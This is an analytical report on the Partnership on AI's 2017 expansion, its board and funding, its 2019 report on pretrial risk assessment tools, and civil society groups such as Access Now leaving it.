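# The Partnership on AI's May 2017 expansion and how well its multistakeholder model worked

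## What the Partnership promised in May 2017 and how it was governed

The Partnership on AI, in full the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society, is a US nonprofit that publishes research and recommended practices for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Its guidance is voluntary. Five technology companies announced it in September 2016: Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its AI laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. The Partnership calls itself multistakeholder, a term for bodies in which companies, academics and civil society (nonprofits independent of business and government, such as rights and consumer groups) work together on shared rules or advice. In May 2017 it took in 22 new partners, fourteen of them nonprofits, and said they would help it build a "diverse, balanced, and global set of perspectives on AI". There has been doubt ever since about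 how much those nonprofits could achieve in a body that the companies had founded and initially funded.

### The founders and the first board

The founders spoke of openness and public trust. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote for DeepMind that AI needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability", and hoped the group would break down barriers between the AI teams of competing companies. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, said in a statement carried by Fortune (2016) that industry researchers took seriously the trust people placed in them. In its founding press release, the Partnership on AI said it would do research and recommend best practices on subjects including fairness, privacy and the reliability of the technology, and publish the results under an open licence. It did not intend to lobby governments. The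 founding companies would supply money and research resources, and share board seats equally with outsiders.

Those outsiders arrived in January 2017, in a statement that MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reprinted in full. Apple, which had worked with the group since before its launch, formally became the sixth founding company. Six independent directors joined the six company ones, and all twelve had equal votes:

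- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory
- Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, a grant-making charity
- Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser

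The people listed as "independent" had varied affiliations. Only Rose came from a rights group, and Amodei came from an organisation that was itself developing AI. The even split was therefore between companies and everyone else, not between companies and their critics. According to Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017), Rose would back out if the Partnership turned out to be toothless.

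### The 22 new partners

On 16 May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced its expansion. A partner is an organisation that the board has admitted; partners contribute to the work but do not govern. The eight new company partners were eBay, Intel, McKinsey & Company, Salesforce, SAP, Sony, Zalando and a start-up named Cogitai. The fourteen nonprofits were a mixed group, and sorting them by type helps:

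| Type | New nonprofit partners |
|---|---|
| Rights, privacy and technology policy | Center for Democracy & Technology; Centre for Internet and Society (India); Electronic Frontier Foundation; Future of Privacy Forum; Human Rights Watch; Upturn |
| Research | Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence; Data & Society Research Institute; Digital Asia Hub; Future of Humanity Institute; Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
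| Other | AI Forum of New Zealand; UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency; XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions |

The ACLU, OpenAI and AAAI were already partners before the expansion, as the announcement showed and Axios (2017) reported for the ACLU. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and UNICEF were new. Accounts of the expansion often mistakenly credit it with bringing in the ACLU, an understandable mistake, since some coverage at the time listed old and new nonprofits together. The Partnership now had seventeen nonprofits, including the three earlier ones, and fourteen companies, counting Google and DeepMind as one.

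By head count, then, "balanced" was a fair description. "Global" was harder to justify, because although the list had members from India, New Zealand, Japan, Germany and Britain, it had no African or Latin American organisation.

The organizations that joined mostly wanted a chance to work with the people building the technology. Data & Society (2017), a research institute, saw AI "surrounded by utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" and thought that grounded research could add clarity and suggest directions for policy and design. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford planned to concentrate on safety. It had already written papers with DeepMind on how to stop learning systems from interfering when a human interrupts them, and its director, Nick Bostrom, looked forward to more such collaboration. In Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies*,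 the group's senior counsel, Brenda Leong, offered expertise in data ethics and transparency. In a statement published by the Partnership on AI, Rose welcomed "a seat at the table" with the leaders of science and industry.

In these statements, none of the joiners asked the companies to commit to anything. They were betting that early access would let them influence people who had not yet settled how to behave. The bet was reasonable in 2017, when there was little AI regulation to campaign for, but it left them without an agreed standard for judging the results. On the day of the announcement, Roman (2017), in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, wondered how much influence the nonprofits would have on issues where good practice might conflict with the companies' business interests.

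### What became of the four initiatives

The Partnership announced plans for four initiatives: working groups to research and develop best practices; a Civil Society Fellowship to help people at nonprofits who wanted to collaborate on AI and society; an "AI, People, and Society" best-paper award across several academic conferences; and a series of AI Grand Challenges to encourage ambitious work on long-term social problems. The Partnership had no executive director yet, which probably explains why little happened for the rest of the year.

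The Partnership on AI went ahead with its working groups in 2018, announcing the launch of one on labour and the economy on 25 April, one on fair, transparent and accountable AI on 10 May, and one on safety-critical AI (systems whose failure could injure people) on 24 May. It published their charters that August. By then it had an executive director, Terah Lyons, who told a House subcommittee that partners opted into whichever group they liked and that each group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). A fourth group, on social and societal influences, also dates from 2018.

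The Civil Society Fellowship seems never to have opened under that name. In her testimony, Lyons described a wider programme of support for civil society organisations as still in its early stages. In January 2019, the Partnership announced a general research fellowship. According to its *Call for Applications*, researchers from any discipline could apply to spend between six months and two years at its San Francisco office, with financial support available for those from civil society, advocacy and academic institutions. This benefits researchers who can move to San Francisco, but does much less for a small rights group that needs its only technologist at home and wants help reading drafts.

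The best-paper award survived in a smaller form, as prizes the Partnership sponsored at a single conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES). AAAI, itself a partner, had created the conference with another scientific society. The 2018 prize went to a paper on the dangers of talking about AI as a race, as CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, reported. Stephen Cave, who represented the Leverhulme Centre at the Partnership, was one of its two authors. The sponsorship did at least reward work that could embarrass companies. In 2019 the best-student-paper prize, listed by AIES, went to Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini for a study of what happens after auditors publicly name commercial AI products with biased results.

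There is no sign that the Grand Challenges series ever began. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's timeline of its first ten years, has no entry for it. The nearest thing is the 2019 Deepfake Detection Challenge, a single contest on spotting AI-forged media. The missing entry is weak evidence on its own, because the timeline also omits the paper award, which certainly existed, but a series of public challenges would be hard to hold without anybody noticing.

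### Equal seats and unequal influence

The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page sets out the board's rules. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which rotates each year, so that their common ownership does not give them two votes. The board must approve every new partner. It also approves the overall research and strategic framework, but directors do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. The Partnership says this last rule keeps directors from dictating findings, even when those findings go against the founding companies' profit interests.

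These are better rules than many industry-founded bodies have, and the rule on findings is the strongest of them. Under that rule, no director, whether from Microsoft or the ACLU, can strike out a paragraph or insist on one. Civil society therefore had to influence publications through the working groups and the staff, because its half of the board gave it no direct say over them.

The founding companies' directors sat on the board "on behalf of their institutions", according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018), while the Partnership recruited its nonprofit directors as individuals with suitable backgrounds. When LeCun stepped down, another Facebook employee took the company's seat. None of the fourteen nonprofits that joined in May 2017 got a vote by joining. The nonprofit side may also have been slower to fill its vacancies. The tax filing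 for 2018 names nine directors, six from the founding companies and three from elsewhere (Rose, Sears and Furman). That list may well be incomplete, because the next year's filing omits Rose, although the filings before and after it include Rose, and because the Partnership described the board as evenly divided in November 2018.

The founding companies' hold on the chair was clearer. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair from the beginning until October 2023, when the Partnership on AI (2023) announced Jerremy Holland of Apple as his successor. In 2026 the role passed outside the founding companies for the first time, to Jatin Aythora of the BBC, as the Partnership on AI announced. A chair has one vote, like any other director, but usually has considerable influence over the agenda. By then the Partnership had also loosened the founders' hold on the board. In *Updated bylaws expand size and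 grow diversity of voices on Board*, the Partnership on AI planned to enlarge the board to 18, kept a guaranteed balance between for-profit and public-benefit directors, and opened the company seats to firms that were not founders.

A large company can also assign paid staff to a working group, and reading drafts about AI policy is close to their ordinary job. A rights group has to take the time for this from litigation or campaigning. Lyons acknowledged to Congress that civil society organisations "face unique challenges" in supporting work that is often voluntary. The Partnership did not create the Civil Society Fellowship it had planned. This matters less as a broken promise than because the fellowship was the part of the May 2017 plan aimed at this gap.

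The companies also had an advantage that no bylaw could remove, because the Partnership's recommendations take effect only if companies follow them. A company that loses an argument in a working group can decline to adopt the result, while a nonprofit's only comparable leverage is to withhold its name.

Even if all partners had equal influence, it would be unclear whom the nonprofits represented. The Partnership announced that the new partners would "strengthen and broaden our representation", but nobody elected them. They applied or accepted an invitation, and a board on which companies held half the seats admitted them. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) point out that what self-selected participants produce may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, meaning general acceptance that a decision was made fairly and with care. They make this point about public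 participation exercises and discuss the Partnership separately, as an example of a multistakeholder body. But they say that a panel chosen by lot to mirror the population, which can still hear from experts and interested groups, has a stronger claim to legitimacy than either.

The Partnership could answer that it never claimed to represent the public as a parliament does, and that Human Rights Watch is worth hearing because it knows about human rights abuses, whoever chose it. That seems right, but experts' agreement is not the public's agreement, and a company that cites the Partnership's process as proof of public consent is claiming too much. The Partnership has itself admitted to gaps in its membership. In its 2020 *PAI Program Initiative Fellowship* notice, it advertised for a fellow to find ways of including perspectives that were "under represented" among its partners.

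### Who pays

The founding companies initially funded the Partnership with multi-year grants. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from its US tax filings, as collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
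| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership built up a reserve in its first two years, then spent more than it received in each of the next five, which cut the reserve by about half. By the end of 2023 the reserve covered less than one year's spending, so the Partnership needed its donors to give again. In 2025, according to the Partnership, companies provided 53% of its revenue and philanthropy 47%. Its philanthropic backers have included the Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations.

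The objection to corporate funding is that companies can steer a body they pay for, even without asking it to change a finding. Staff who know where next year's budget comes from may avoid a subject or soften a recommendation before anyone complains. The Partnership replies that its primary corporate funding is general operating support, which the law treats as a charitable gift with no earmark and nothing promised in return. It adopted this form so that corporate funders would not have undue influence over its agenda or particular programmes.

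This meets part of the objection, because a company that gives on these terms cannot use the gift to buy a study of its own choosing. It can still decline to give again, and a gift with no earmark is, if anything, easier to withdraw quietly than a contract for a named project. The philanthropic 47% offers some protection, since the Partnership could survive the loss of any one company, though probably not of all of them at once. The accounts show only an incentive, not that steering happened. Finding out whether anyone acted on that incentive requires looking at what the Partnership published and what its members then did.

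### Three questions for the record

Three questions can be put to each episode in the Partnership's later history:

- **Did civil society shape what the Partnership published?** The best evidence would be a text that says something the companies would rather it had not, or that changed after a nonprofit objected. A list of nonprofits thanked at the back proves very little.
- **Did companies change what they did?** Signing a document is weaker evidence than altering a product or a policy, and a change counts for more if the company was not already planning it.
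- **Did the groups find it worth staying?** Eleven of the fourteen nonprofits from May 2017 were still on the partner list for 2025, while Access Now, a digital rights group outside that original intake, resigned in 2020. Staying costs a partner little, so a departure with stated reasons may tell us more than a name that remains on a list.

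## The 2019 report on risk assessment algorithms in criminal justice

The Partnership's first research report, released on 26 April 2019, was about software that American courts use to help decide who stays in jail before trial. A pretrial risk assessment tool estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime after release. With many of these tools, staff simply add up points for traits that research has linked to those outcomes, as the Legislative Analyst's Office explained in *Proposition 25* (2020), a guide for Californian voters. One tool adds points for being under 22 and for having repeatedly missed court. The total determines the person's risk level, which helps a judge or official decide whether to release them and on what conditions.

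Most courts and counties in California use such tools voluntarily. Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which the state legislature passed in 2018, would have required them and abolished cash bail, under which people who cannot pay for their release generally stay in jail. People arrested for most minor offences would have gone home within twelve hours. Staff would have scored nearly everyone else for risk, released those at low risk and kept those at high risk in jail until their first court hearing. Each court would have made its own rules for people at medium risk.

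The Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, proposed rules for using the tools in late 2018, and several partners sent comments. Human Rights Watch (2018), which had opposed the bill, found that the draft had no meaningful safeguards against abuse of the tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) urged the council to restrict them. The Partnership's staff began writing a joint statement to the council, and their work grew into a report on the whole country.

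### How the Partnership wrote it

The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* says that staff wrote it with many partners, above all members of the working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI. Between 30 and 40 of the more than 80 partners suggested changes or drafted passages, and none had to endorse the result. The Partnership warned readers not to take the report as the view of any member, and presented it as an account of opinions widely held among AI researchers. This probably made agreement easier, since companies could help without committing themselves and rights groups without approving of the tools. It also left no partner answerable for the report's recommendations.

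An "overwhelming majority" of the experts the Partnership consulted thought that current tools were not ready to help detain people without an individual hearing. The Partnership openly recorded their main disagreement, which was over whether better tools could ever justify such detention. Some doubted that anyone could collect good enough data, and some members objected on legal procedural grounds as well as technical ones.

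Much of the report's sharpest criticism is in footnotes and side panels, including a long quotation from Human Rights Watch on alternatives to the tools. But the Partnership did advise legislatures to compare a tool, where possible, with other reforms. This is a harder test than comparing it with the judges it would assist, as supporters often do. For example, reminding people of their court dates improves attendance, so a tool could be fairer than a biased judge and still be a worse option than text message reminders.

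### The ten requirements

The Partnership set out ten minimum requirements for responsible use, in three groups:

| Group | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and bias | 1. Training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict |
| | 2. Developers must measure and reduce bias in the statistical model |
| | 3. Tools must not merge different predictions, such as missing court and rearrest, into one score |
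| Use by people | 4. Users must be able to interpret predictions easily |
| | 5. Tools should show how uncertain each prediction is |
| | 6. Users must attend training on the tools' limits |
| Transparency and accountability | 7. Policymakers must make sure that the tools reflect public policy goals |
| | 8. Designs and training data must be open to outside review |
| | 9. Tools must keep records that let defendants reproduce and challenge a score |
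| | 10. Jurisdictions must monitor and audit tools after they introduce them |

Requirement 1 is especially hard to meet. A court wants to know whether a person will commit a crime, but nobody has complete records of who commits crimes. Developers often use arrest records instead, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. The Partnership gave the example of marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at similar rates, though police are much more likely to arrest Black Americans for possessing it.

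Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods carry marijuana, but police arrest 10 of those 200 in one neighbourhood and 50 in the other. A tool trained on those arrests could rate people from the second neighbourhood as five times as risky, though they break the law equally often. It could do this without their addresses, because questions about their own or their friends' past arrests could provide much the same information. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the mistake, because developers test the tool on arrest records held back from training.

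The Partnership proposed correcting the arrest figures using a separate source, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed, and then finding an accepted way to check the correction. It knew of no tool built this way. The size of the error varies, though. Police hear about nearly all bank robberies, and the Partnership cited research suggesting that for some crimes in some places, arrest rates match the surveys fairly well.

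Requirement 2 involves a choice that statistics cannot settle. A tool could be considered fair if a score of 60% means a 60% chance of reoffending whatever a person's race, or if people who will not reoffend are equally likely to get a high score whatever their race. When recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot meet both standards, so someone has to decide which matters more.

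People can misread even a sound score. On one tool's five-level scale, only 35% of defendants at the top level missed court or were rearrested, but a judge might reasonably assume that level meant a risk above 80%.

The Partnership concluded that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. It did not grade the tools individually, and it acknowledged that there was too little public information about most of them to check every requirement. The conclusion is therefore an expert judgement rather than an audit, although a tool too secret to examine already fails Requirement 8. In the Partnership on AI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), Logan Koepke of Upturn, one of the May 2017 partners, reported knowing of no US jurisdiction that was close to meeting the requirements.

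### A call to stop, or a recipe

Readers could take such a list as a call to stop using the tools or as instructions for making them acceptable, and the Partnership encouraged both readings. Its press release advised policymakers either to keep the tools out of decisions to jail people or to meet the requirements by setting standards. The report ends with much the same options.

In 2019, following the report's requirements would have had much the same practical effect as banning the use of risk scores to detain people. No tool met the requirements, and Requirement 1 alone called for major new data collection. A court that followed them could perhaps have kept using scores to release people, which the Partnership thought might be reasonable.

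Some people think it is wrong to jail anyone based on how similar people have behaved, but a tool could meet all ten of the report's requirements and still be used this way. The Partnership called this a fundamental question but did not write a requirement about it. It also reported that many members feared officials would set easy standards and carry on as before.

Arnold Ventures, a prominent backer of risk assessment tools, responded to the list within four days. It had put millions into research on risk assessment and had its own tool, the Public Safety Assessment. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), it agreed with the principles and defended its tool as open to study, but did not mention the finding that no existing tool qualified. This shows that a supporter could treat the list as a plan for improvement, but not that the Partnership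 wrote the list to please supporters or that the Public Safety Assessment met it. Arnold Ventures had already published the tool's formula and stressed training and judges' discretion, so it could agree with parts of the list without changing anything.

Groups with no corporate founders also proposed conditions for tools they distrusted. In *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, Koepke argued on behalf of Upturn and several civil rights groups that the draft rules needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible. People who dislike a law often try to improve it once it has passed. The Partnership's list of conditions is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that companies had softened its position.

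### Ochigame's criticism and the unnamed contributors

Rodrigo Ochigame had better evidence, from inside a partner organisation. Ochigame had been a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, under the lab's director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame's account of that time, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions, and that the Partnership was a key part of the effort.

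By this account, the Partnership's staff asked academic members in November 2018 to contribute to the statement on SB 10, saying there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose pretrial tools outright, and one complained that the draft treated the matter as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito stayed, but told the co-chair of a hedge fund that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as risk scores for bail.

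The staff responded to the criticism by adding to the final version that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and said it was easy to make because none of the Partnership's major companies sold pretrial tools.

The Partnership does not seem to have replied publicly, so its published text is the closest thing to a reply. That text is stronger than Ochigame's description suggests. The April 2019 press release includes the sentence about hearings almost unchanged, but it also includes the advice to consider avoiding the tools altogether, which Ochigame leaves out. The report also warned against setting standards that "gloss over" the problems and against continuing to use the tools without considering other reforms.

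The episode is mixed evidence on whether civil society shaped the text. Academics objected and the wording changed, but they had wanted the Partnership to reject the tools, and it did not. The emails are good evidence of what the lab's staff thought at the time, though Ochigame was a party to the dispute and chose which ones to quote.

The point about sales is harder to answer because no major company in the Partnership stood to lose business, so the report doesn't show how the Partnership would act when one did. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, told VentureBeat that it had chosen criminal justice because people's liberty was at stake. That is a good reason, and SB 10 made the subject urgent. But Microsoft and Amazon were then getting more publicity for selling facial recognition, and the Partnership later declined to take a position on that technology.

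Xiang also declined to name the organisations that had contributed directly, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, a rights group drafted the passage on alternatives or a company had a stronger passage removed. The press release quoted Koepke and a Microsoft researcher, but the quotations do not show who changed what. Anonymity may have let company employees speak more freely. The Partnership could have withheld their names and still published the successive drafts, or a summary of the objections and how it responded to each.

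### What happened afterwards

The Partnership was blunter a year later. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Attorney General William Barr told federal prisons to move some vulnerable prisoners to home confinement. Only those who scored at the lowest risk level on PATTERN, a tool for predicting rearrest, could get priority. On 30 April the Partnership published a paper opposing this use of PATTERN and introduced it in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*. PATTERN treated the risk of rearrest, largely for low-level crimes, as a danger to the public. Its developers had not designed it for prisoners sent home early, and it did not account for illness.

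This time there was no list of conditions. But the Partnership's staff wrote the paper, with a notice that it did not reflect any member's views. They also acknowledged that PATTERN might still be useful for its original purpose of guiding rehabilitation programmes.

The Marshall Project had already made the case on 28 March in *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020), which found that only 7% of Black men would be rated low-risk enough to qualify. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020) followed on 3 April. In a later account, *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*, the Partnership on AI put the figure for white men at 30% but did not claim to have changed the policy. The Justice Department eventually adjusted PATTERN so that more Black and Hispanic prisoners could join programmes leading to earlier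 release. NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners* said the pressure for this came from scholars and justice advocates, and did not name the Partnership.

SB 10 never took effect. The bail industry forced a referendum that suspended the law in January 2019, three months before the Partnership's report came out. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020) reported that the industry spent $10 million against it, while supporters raised $13.6 million. HuffPost reported that Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California also opposed the law, warning of racial bias in the tools. Racial bias was one of the Partnership's concerns too, but Human Rights Watch was already fighting the bill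 before the report came out. VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms* explained the defeat without mentioning the Partnership.

The vote kept cash bail and let counties keep using their tools. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page, a separate law, Senate Bill 36, now requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish information about them. The council must also report each year on possible bias. These duties resemble Requirements 8 and 10, but the 2019 report cannot have prompted the bill, which senators introduced on 3 December 2018, according to the California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2019).

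In 2025 the Judicial Council of California opposed a bill to regulate automated decisions, partly because the bill would stop courts from using pretrial tools. The council's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) called the tools "generally accurate" in determining rates of reoffending and court appearance. If the council counts new arrests as reoffending, the Partnership's objection to arrest data applies to this claim too.

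## Access Now's resignation in 2020, and who else left or stayed

Access Now is an international digital rights group. It gives technical help to people at risk online, campaigns on technology policy and organises RightsCon, a conference on human rights in the digital age. On 13 October 2020 it published a letter resigning from the Partnership. It was not one of the May 2017 partners and had joined only about a year earlier, as one of nine new partners named in the Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice*.

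### From the joining statement to the letter

When Access Now joined, it hoped to contribute to "evidence-based policies and best practises" that would make AI benefit people, and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harm to human rights. One of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, sat on the European Union's expert group on AI and had contributed to its ethics guidelines. Access Now saw the Partnership as a chance to continue this work on a broader scale. But it already believed that ethical principles could only be a first step and had to be accompanied by binding safeguards.

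The Partnership's guidance is voluntary, so some of the disappointment over its lack of enforcement was foreseeable. Access Now had also hoped, more modestly, for recommendations that companies would use in their everyday work, which the Partnership had offered from the start.

In its letter, Access Now repeated the hope for evidence-based policies almost word for word and explained why it had given up on it. It was polite about the people it had met, but it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had not seen member companies change their attitude, or the Partnership encourage them to consult civil society systematically. The partners' views also differed so radically that their joint publications were of little use to a group that wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other mass surveillance tools.

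The complaint that civil society's role was shrinking concerns how the Partnership was run, and the Partnership could have addressed it, for instance by paying nonprofits for their time. The complaint is also hard to check, because Access Now gave no example of a meeting that excluded it or a draft that ignored its comments, and one year is a short time to see a trend.

Membership counts do not show how much influence civil society had in the Partnership on AI, because a group can be a partner and have no influence. In February 2021 the Partnership had 52 nonprofit, 26 academic, 17 industry and three media partners. For 2023 it reported 74 civil society partners and 19 from industry. The categories were also loose, as the 74 civil society partners named in its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which the Partnership had counted as industry three years earlier.

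The complaint about companies is also partly about procedure. The Partnership could not make a company agree with a rights group, but it could have asked companies to answer recommendations in writing. Systematic consultation is a modest request, since it doesn't require any company to give up a product. So if Access Now was right, this is probably the most damaging part of its letter, though it again gave no details.

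No procedural change, such as more seats or longer comment periods, could have brought a company selling facial recognition and a group trying to ban it to the same recommendation. Access Now supported human rights impact assessments and "red lines", meaning uses of a technology that nobody may permit. It contrasted these with approaches based on ethics, risk or "sandboxing", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Unlike a red line, those approaches generally assume that a technology can go ahead on some terms.

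Access Now accepted this, writing that the Partnership's publications "cannot match" its position. It also had a better use for its time, because more governments were considering bans. For these reasons, Access Now might have left even a well-run Partnership.

### The dispute over facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with stored images to confirm who someone is or identify a stranger. Partners disagreed about it. According to VentureBeat (2020), Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF had led or supported bans in major cities, state legislatures and Congress.

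The Partnership on AI's *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) defines the systems, illustrates how they work and lists questions for policymakers to ask about them. Its scope excluded recommendations on the technology's use. In a press release of 19 February, *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), the Partnership offered the paper to policymakers, journalists and the public as a shared language for the debate.

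An explainer of this kind can help a city council drafting a ban, for example, to work out whether its wording would cover unlocking a phone as well as searching a crowd. But it doesn't help the council decide whether the police should have the technology at all.

The Partnership's staff could have gone further and criticised facial recognition without requiring partners to endorse the criticism. The Partnership had already criticised pretrial tools this way, and two months after the explainer its staff opposed the use of PATTERN on similar terms.

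The Partnership took no position on facial recognition, where two of its companies had sales to lose. This fits Ochigame's criticism that its earlier concessions on criminal justice cost its companies nothing. The evidence of a pattern is thin, because there are only a couple of cases and the Partnership had its own explanation for its silence, but facial recognition was the closest thing to a test of that criticism by 2020.

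In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to American police. This was a real change in what companies did, four months before Access Now complained that their attitudes had not changed. But it was temporary, applied to only one kind of customer, and was much less than Access Now wanted. VentureBeat described the decisions in the context of the protests and didn't mention any role for the Partnership.

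### Lyons's reply

Lyons, the executive director, answered the letter in comments to VentureBeat, arguing mainly that change takes time. Lyons hoped to see results over the following year from the Partnership's close work with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. Reaching consensus among such different organisations was difficult and could not be rushed, Lyons said, and the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. "It's definitely been a learning journey for us," Lyons said.

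Lyons also thought the work was already showing results in "incremental choices" by corporate members. As an example, Lyons cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which the Partnership oversaw. Lyons also said the Partnership's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had "really influenced" how companies thought about these problems and dealt with them internally, but would not name the companies or organisations that had taken part in that work.

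On facial recognition, Lyons said that the Partnership decided case by case whether to take a position, based on where it could have the most impact, and that it would not always be the best placed to do so. When it took no position, she said, it still tried to keep the debate well informed and help its partners talk to one another directly.

The argument about time is reasonable, since large companies change slowly. But if civil society's role was shrinking, as the complaint held, more time would make that worse. Lyons's reported comments did not address this complaint.

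The named example is weak because entering a contest to detect forgeries does not change a company's own products, and Facebook and Microsoft had their own reasons to want better detection. The unnamed examples could be much stronger, but nobody outside the Partnership can check them. Companies may have needed confidentiality to discuss their problems frankly, but even an anonymous account of one altered product would have given readers some evidence to assess.

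Lyons left a few months later. The Partnership on AI published its report on 2020 in February 2021. The introduction, by acting executive director Rebecca Finlay, did not mention Access Now. Under "Impact", the report lists publications, workshops, a fellowship and a citation in recommendations to Congress, but no case of a company changing a product or policy. Four months was too short to test Lyons's forecast, but the absence is telling because the Partnership was choosing its own best examples.

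If a body that can offer only voluntary guidance chooses its subjects by likely impact, it will tend to avoid those on which its largest members would refuse to change, even if nobody asks it to. The case-by-case rule has this drawback, although it sounds sensible for a small organisation.

VentureBeat pointed to a second subject of this sort, AI's part in concentrating power in technology companies. In the week before the letter, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives had finished a sixteen-month investigation and concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founding companies of the Partnership, were monopolies. It found that large technology companies had used AI, and bought AI start-ups, to extend their advantage. Lyons said that the Partnership had produced no research on the subject and had no steering committee for it. The Partnership did have a new initiative on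 sharing AI's economic gains more widely, which touches on the same problem but can proceed without a judgment on whether the founders are too powerful.

### Which of the May 2017 partners remain

If Access Now's experience was typical, other nonprofits might have left too. The Partnership thanks its partners by name in its annual reports, so readers can follow the 22 organisations of May 2017 over time. The table uses the Partnership on AI's lists from February 2021 and March 2024, the list in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), and the list it published in March 2026.

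| List | Nonprofits remaining, of 14 | Companies remaining, of 8 | Gone since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 13 | 3 | Human Rights Watch; Cogitai, eBay, Salesforce, SAP, Zalando |
| March 2024 | 11 | 3 | EFF; Future of Humanity Institute |
| July 2025 | 11 | 2 | McKinsey & Company |
| March 2026 | 11 | 2 | None |

Intel and Sony are the two remaining companies. Every founding company is on all four lists. The Partnership's online directory of nonprofits has no entry for EFF or the Future of Humanity Institute, which matches two of the absences in the table. The Partnership has grown overall, from 98 partners in February 2021 to the 142 listed on its *Our Partners* page.

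The nonprofits that joined in May 2017 have stayed at a much higher rate than the companies that joined with them. If civil society had broadly given up on the Partnership, more of the nonprofits would probably have left. But a group can stay on the list for years without attending a meeting, so the count is better evidence that few groups thought the Partnership worth quitting than that many found it useful.

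The nonprofits that left included Human Rights Watch and EFF, which were among the best-known campaigners in the original intake. Amnesty International, which joined later, had also left by February 2021. VentureBeat described Amnesty and Human Rights Watch as members in October 2020, so both could have left after Access Now's letter, but there is no evidence of a walkout by human rights groups. VentureBeat may have relied on an old list, and the Partnership's reports give no reasons for any departure.

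EFF stayed on the Partnership's list after Access Now left but disappeared from it some time in the next three years, apparently without explaining why. In 2013, EFF had publicly withdrawn from the Global Network Initiative, another body of companies and rights groups. It said then that revelations of US government surveillance had made it lose confidence in the corporate members' ability to speak freely about their security systems. Its silence about the Partnership makes it somewhat more likely that its membership lapsed than that it left in protest. The Future of Humanity Institute's absence is easier to explain because it closed in 2024, although it was already missing from the list published that March.

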